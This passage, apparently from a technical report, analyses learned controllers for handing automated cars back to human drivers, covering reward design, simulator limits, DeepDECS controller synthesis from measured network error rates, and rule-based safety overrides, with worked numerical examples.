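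A rejection also settles a request immediately, so these errors could have made the network look faster. But even if each had saved 40 seconds, the longest the tree ever took, together they would account for only about half of the difference.

The million test drives make these averages precise, but they test only one trained network. Training the same design again from a different random start can produce a noticeably different policy, and the thesis does not measure that variation. The network also received more tuning than the tree. Latoškinas tried several learning algorithms and reward designs, then tested settings in 50 trials, while the tree was "designed based on intuition".

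### How a small change in the reward changes the policy

Latoškinas's earlier reward designs show how much the network's behaviour depends on the penalties. Without the half-point penalty for doing nothing, the network missed an available shift in 1.03% of its actions, compared with 0.00036% in the final version. When doing nothing and unnecessary preparation both cost one point, the network used preparation as a way to wait, and unnecessary preparations rose to about 0.42% of actions.

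A reward can also fail to distinguish policies that behave very differently. In *Reinforcement Learning for Switching of Semiautomated Vehicles Under Uncomfortable Driving Situations*, Ceren Ugurlu had a program respond to traffic jams, poor visibility, long trips and time pressure. The DQN scored 92% on decision efficiency, which mainly measures how many of these situations the program resolved, and the tree scored 68%. Yet their average rewards were almost identical, at 5.10 and 5.11. About a third of each policy's actions were unsafe by the thesis's definition. Another learning method reduced that share to 22%, but it mostly did nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Switching Control of Semi-automated Vehicles with Driver Fatigue*, Irem Uğurlu (2021) reports that some learned policies performed better than expected and others worse.

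A reward can also make a program hand over too often. Take the values from the first harm table: 1 unit of harm for a takeover by a ready driver, 100 for an unsafe takeover and 10 for a stop. If the reward is simply the harm with a minus sign, the program learns the threshold of 0.91. Now suppose the designer finds that the car stops too often and adds a bonus *B* for completing the drive, which the car earns only if a ready driver takes over. Handing over is then the better choice when

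*p*(*B* − 1) − 100(1 − *p*) > −10, or *p* > 90 / (99 + *B*)

Suppose 1,000 drivers receive a takeover request. Of these, 600 are alert and 99% likely to be ready, 300 are using a phone and 80% likely to be ready, and 100 have just woken up and are 50% likely to be ready.

| Bonus | Threshold | Who gets control | Unsafe takeovers | Needless refusals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | Alert drivers | 6 | 290 | 5,194 |
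| 50 | 0.60 | Alert drivers and phone users | 66 | 50 | 8,434 |
| 100 | 0.45 | Everyone | 116 | 0 | 12,484 |

With a bonus of 50, the program causes 11 times as many unsafe takeovers as it does without one. The training log would look excellent, because with this bonus the riskier policy earns 33,266 points and the cautious one only 24,506. More training would not help, since the program has already found the best policy for its reward. The designer could discover the problem by counting unsafe takeovers separately, as long as the simulator models them accurately.

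### The driver inside the simulator

In Bakos's simulation, the chance of an accident falls from 10% per step to zero when the countdown to readiness ends, whatever the driver was doing before. If an engineer used this model for drivers who had just woken up, it would treat them as fully alert after ten steps. A program could train on a million of these simulated drivers without ever having a crash caused by lingering drowsiness. This error would come from the simulator rather than from a rule's labels, and engineers may find it harder to notice there because the program appears to have learned from experience.

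Both simulators also give the program the driver's readiness time as a known number, which removes much of the problem that the Michigan forest and DeepTake had difficulty solving. When that number is exact, a short list of rules can use it almost perfectly, so a learned policy can do little better. Bakos and Latoškinas both expect a learned policy to handle noisy measurements better than a tree, but neither tested this.

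An engineer could test whether the network is worth its extra complexity by adding errors of several seconds to the readiness times and training the network on the noisy version. A tree that hands over as soon as the estimate reaches zero would then give some drivers control too early. A fair comparison would let the tree's author add a safety margin, such as waiting three more seconds, and tune it on the same simulated drives. The network would be worth using if it still did better on new drives with errors of a different size. The 2021 theses used standard algorithms and exact inputs, so they leave this question open.

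## A learned predictor inside a verified controller

Unlike the Delft simulators, a real car has to estimate from its sensors how long the driver needs to get ready. A trained neural network may be the best tool for that, but nobody can prove that all its estimates are right. Safe-SCAD, a project in the University of York's assurance programme, tried instead to prove that the decisions based on those estimates keep risk within stated limits. Engineers measure how often the network is wrong, and software computes a controller that should stay within the limits despite those errors.

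The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes the result as a proof of concept. The network predicts how the driver would respond to a takeover request, and the controller uses lights, sounds or vibration to alert a driver who is not attentive enough. The University of York worked with Carnegie Mellon University and with the University of Virginia, where the DeepTake experiment took place.

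The controller issues alerts meant to keep the driver fit to take over before any request comes. It doesn't decide who drives, but engineers could use the same method for the handover by replacing the alerts with actions such as "give control" and "stop".

### How the method allows for the network's errors

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called DeepDECS. A discrete-event controller is a program that picks a response each time an event occurs, such as a new reading of the driver's state.

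The engineers first run the network on test examples with known answers. They count the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true class. They keep separate counts for answers that pass and fail certain checks, which the car can repeat on the road. Calinescu and colleagues used two:

- The confidence check passes an answer if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.8, after a correction that brings these probabilities closer to the network's real accuracy.
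- The robustness check passes an answer if no small change to the input would alter it.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, reports results for a mobile robot whose network predicts collisions. Of 49,000 test examples, 28,843 passed the confidence check. When the robot's path was clear, the network recognised this in 95% of the examples that passed and only 50% of those that failed. A controller that also receives the result of the check can act on the predictions that pass and be careful with the rest.

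Next, the engineers model the car and driver as a Markov chain, a list of possible states with the probability of moving from each to the next. They begin by pretending that the controller can observe the driver's true state. Software then adds the network's answer and the check result to the model, using the counts from the test:

P(answer *a*, check result *v* | true class *k*) = class-*k* examples with answer *a* and result *v* / all class-*k* examples

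(The worked example in the 2024 paper divides by the class-*k* examples with the same check result, which would make the probabilities for each class add up to 2. The formula is the version to use.)

The model still tracks the true state because the risk depends on it, but the controller may react only to the answer and the check result.

Finally, a search program generates controllers, and a model checker calculates the expected risk of each one from the Markov chain. The program discards any controller that breaks a limit. It keeps the remaining controllers that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other controller improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. Engineers then choose among these.

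Calinescu and colleagues prove that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can always ignore it. Even a check that is consistently wrong is useful, because the counts show that the answers it marks "fail" can be trusted.

### Results for driver alerts

In the driver case, a network with DeepTake's design classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The researchers trained it on 60% of the data from the DeepTake experiment, used 15% for calibration and validation, and kept 25% to measure the network's errors. The car has three alerts that can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The controller assigns one combination to each pair of driver class and check result.

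Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk could not exceed 100 and the expected nuisance to the driver could not exceed 6,000. Both are scores that build up in the model, so a risk of 100 cannot be converted into a number of crashes. Within these limits, the search had to make both scores as low as possible. There were too many controllers to try them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The search took five hours on five processors.

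To judge the results, they computed the ideal trade-off, which a controller could achieve if it always knew the driver's true state. The table gives the average distance between this ideal and the trade-off each set of controllers achieved, as reported in the 2022 version.

| Checks on the network's answers | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|
| None | 300.16 |
| Robustness only | 77.85 |
| Confidence only | 48.35 |
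| Both | 40.78 |

The confidence check brings most of the improvement and takes only 0.2 milliseconds per answer, while both checks together take about 110 milliseconds. However, the distance combines risk, which the limits cap at 100, with nuisance, which they cap at 6,000, so a distance of 300 must consist mostly of nuisance. The checks clearly spare the driver many unneeded alerts, but how far they reduce risk is much less clear from the table.

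The researchers also designed controllers as though the network were always right. None of these met both limits even in the researchers' predictions, and their results in the model differed considerably from those predictions.

The network was often wrong. A chart in the 2022 version appears to show that, without any checks, it recognised about 85% of attentive drivers, 49% of semi-attentive ones and 65% of inattentive ones, and mistook one in five inattentive drivers for attentive ones. Its overall accuracy therefore cannot have exceeded 85%, compared with the 93% reported for DeepTake's predictions of takeover time. Finding controllers that meet the limits with such a mediocre network is an achievement, provided the model of how drivers respond to alerts is accurate.

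Calinescu and colleagues describe no simulator test of the driver controllers. They did run the robot's controllers in a simulator, and the results came closer to the predictions as the journeys got longer. In the 2024 paper, Level 3 drivers must stay aware of the situation at all times, which is stricter than what UN Regulation No. 157 requires. A driver who is allowed to watch a film may find these alerts more of a nuisance than the model assumes.

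### When the miss rate rises

A much smaller version, with invented numbers, shows how measured errors change the controller. Every ten seconds, a network classifies the driver as attentive or inattentive, and the controller decides whether to sound a chime. A 45-minute trip has 270 of these steps. An attentive driver loses attention with probability 0.1 per step. An inattentive driver regains it with probability 0.6 if the chime sounds and 0.1 if it doesn't. The controller must keep the driver's inattention to an average of at most 45 steps per trip. Of the controllers that meet this limit, the engineer wants the one that sounds the fewest unneeded chimes.

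The test data give this confusion matrix:

| | Network answers "attentive" | Network answers "inattentive" |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 attentive examples** | 900 | 100 |
| **500 inattentive examples** | 50 | 450 |

The network misses 50 of the 500 inattentive examples, or 10%. If the chime sounds whenever the answer is "inattentive", an inattentive driver regains attention in the next step with probability

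0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

Let *i* be the long-run share of time the driver is inattentive. The driver must lose and regain attention equally often, so 0.1 × (1 − *i*) = 0.55 × *i*. This gives *i* = 15.4%, or 41.5 steps per trip, and the controller meets the limit.

Now suppose a new test shows that the network misses 150 of the 500 inattentive examples, or 30%. The probability of recovery falls to 0.45 and the driver is inattentive for 49.1 steps, which breaks the limit. If the controller receives only the network's answer, it has to sound the chime at every step.

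A confidence check is a better option. Suppose the network has low confidence on 100 of the 150 inattentive examples it misses and on 150 of the 900 attentive examples it gets right. The controller can then sound the chime when the network outputs "inattentive" or has low confidence.

| Miss rate | When the chime sounds | Inattentive steps | Unneeded chimes | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
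| 10% | Answer is "inattentive" | 41.5 | 23 | Yes |
| 30% | Answer is "inattentive" | 49.1 | 22 | No |
| 30% | Answer is "inattentive" or unsure | 41.5 | 57 | Yes |
| 30% | Always | 38.6 | 231 | Yes |

The search would choose the third row. The fourth is probably worse than it looks, because people stop noticing a chime that never stops. If constant use cut the chime's success rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the driver would be inattentive for 54 steps. The model cannot predict this drop unless an engineer builds it in.

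### What has to hold on the road

In the example, the first controller stays within the limit only while the miss rate is 20% or lower. The proof is correct for the model, but it applies to the car only if the car's error rates match the measured ones. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a vision system trained in summer that has to work in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. They propose monitoring for such changes as future work.

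*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this problem by estimating a separate error rate for each environmental condition before building the Markov chain. Suppose all trips are equally long, a fifth of them take place at night, and the network misses 5% of inattentive drivers by day and 30% at night. The average miss rate is then 10%, and the first controller would meet the limit on average, with 41.8 inattentive steps, but a night trip would have 49.1. With separate rates, the engineer would discover this and could use the more cautious controller at night. The method covers only the conditions someone has listed, and the list might not include a driver who woke up a minute ago.

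DeepDECS also treats the measured rates as exact, which is strictly correct only with an unlimited number of test examples. If the engineer had tested 50 inattentive examples and found 5 misses, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 3% to 22%, so the true rate could be too high for the first controller. The uncertainty is even larger for DeepTake's data, which came from only 17 volunteers.

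The DeepDECS model also assumes that the network's output at each step depends only on the driver's true state at that moment. Under this assumption, a network that misses an inattentive driver now is no more likely to miss the same driver ten seconds later. But real errors often persist, for example because the driver's glasses interfere with the eye tracker for the whole trip.

Suppose the network has a 10% miss rate because it always misses inattention in one driver in ten and never misses it in the others. The confusion matrix is the same as before. But the chime never sounds for the driver whose inattention is missed, so that driver is inattentive for 135 of the 270 steps, while the other nine are inattentive for 38.6. The average is 48.2, which exceeds the limit verified in model checking. Blind spots are persistent errors of this kind. Engineers could add a hidden "hard to read" state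 to the Markov chain, but they would need test data grouped by driver to estimate how common that state is.

Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the proof. In the earlier example with 10,000 takeover requests, a rule labelled 900 requests "car", and the network trained on its labels gave control to the driver in 34 of them, a measured miss rate of 3.8%. But 1,000 drivers were actually unready, and the network gave control to 298 of them, a true miss rate of 29.8%. If the same two rates applied to the chime, the model checker would predict 39.6 inattentive steps per trip, while the true figure would be 49.0.

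Neither check is likely to expose this, because a network that has learned to miss the same cases as the rule gives its wrong answer with high confidence, and small changes to the input would not alter that answer. If a manufacturer put the proof into its safety case, an assessor would need to ask who or what had labelled the test data.

### A rule that overrides the learned controller

In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) use a simpler arrangement that requires no error rates. A learned controller runs alongside a rule-based one, and a fixed rule switches to the rule-based controller whenever the learned one would break a safety constraint. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, where an automated car had to turn left at an intersection across the path of one oncoming car that would not give way. They did not test it on takeovers.

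The learned controller operates the throttle. The rule estimates when each car will reach the point where their paths cross by dividing the car's distance from that point by its speed. If the automated car does not have enough time to go first, the rule applies the brakes at the last point from which the car can stop short of the crossing. At 25 km/h, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, that point is 4.8 metres before the place where the car stops.

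During training, the learned controller lost 25 points whenever the rule took over. In the three runs that Aksjonov and Kyrki present, it crossed ahead of the other car once and gave way twice, and the rule never had to brake. They then trained another version without the penalty, which triggered the emergency brake while giving way, and the rule stopped the car. The runs show that the switch works as intended, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

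An engineer can inspect this rule without knowing anything about the network, which is an advantage over a proof that depends on measured rates. But the safety of the whole system then depends on the rule and its inputs. The simulator supplies exact positions and speeds, and the rule treats the other car's speed as constant. If that car is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second, the rule calculates that it will arrive in four seconds, but it will arrive in 2.8 seconds if it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared.

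The reward has terms for speed, lane-keeping and comfort, and a penalty for triggering the rule, but no separate term for a collision. The controller therefore learns about the danger from the other car mainly through this penalty, and training gives it little incentive to avoid a crash that the rule would not predict. Aksjonov and Kyrki list an accurate safety controller and switching rule among the conditions for the method to work.

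The override also needs a safe action to fall back on, which is harder to find in a takeover. At the intersection, the car can stop before it reaches the other car's path. But on a motorway, a rule that overrides the classifier by withholding control from the driver may leave the car stopped in a live lane.

Suppose a carmaker takes the network from the example with 10,000 requests and adds an override based on the same gaze rule that labelled the network's training data. The driver now gets control only if both the network and the rule allow it.

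| | Unsafe takeovers | Needless refusals | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule alone** | 300 | 200 | 28,800 |
| **Network alone** | 298 | 230 | 28,890 |
| **Network with the rule as override** | 294 | 260 | 28,800 |

The override blocks the four visibly unready drivers whom the network would have let through. It does not block the 294 who had just woken up, because they pass the rule as well. It also adds needless refusals, since a ready driver now has to satisfy both the network and the rule. With the values from the first harm table, the combination does exactly as much harm as the rule alone.

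An override helps more when the network has learned from something other than the rule, such as outcome labels that include some from drivers who had just woken up. Suppose this network refuses 240 of the 300 just-woken drivers in the example but gives control to 40 of the visibly unready ones. On its own, it would allow 100 unsafe takeovers. The gaze rule would block those 40 and leave 60, a fifth of the 300 that the rule allows by itself.
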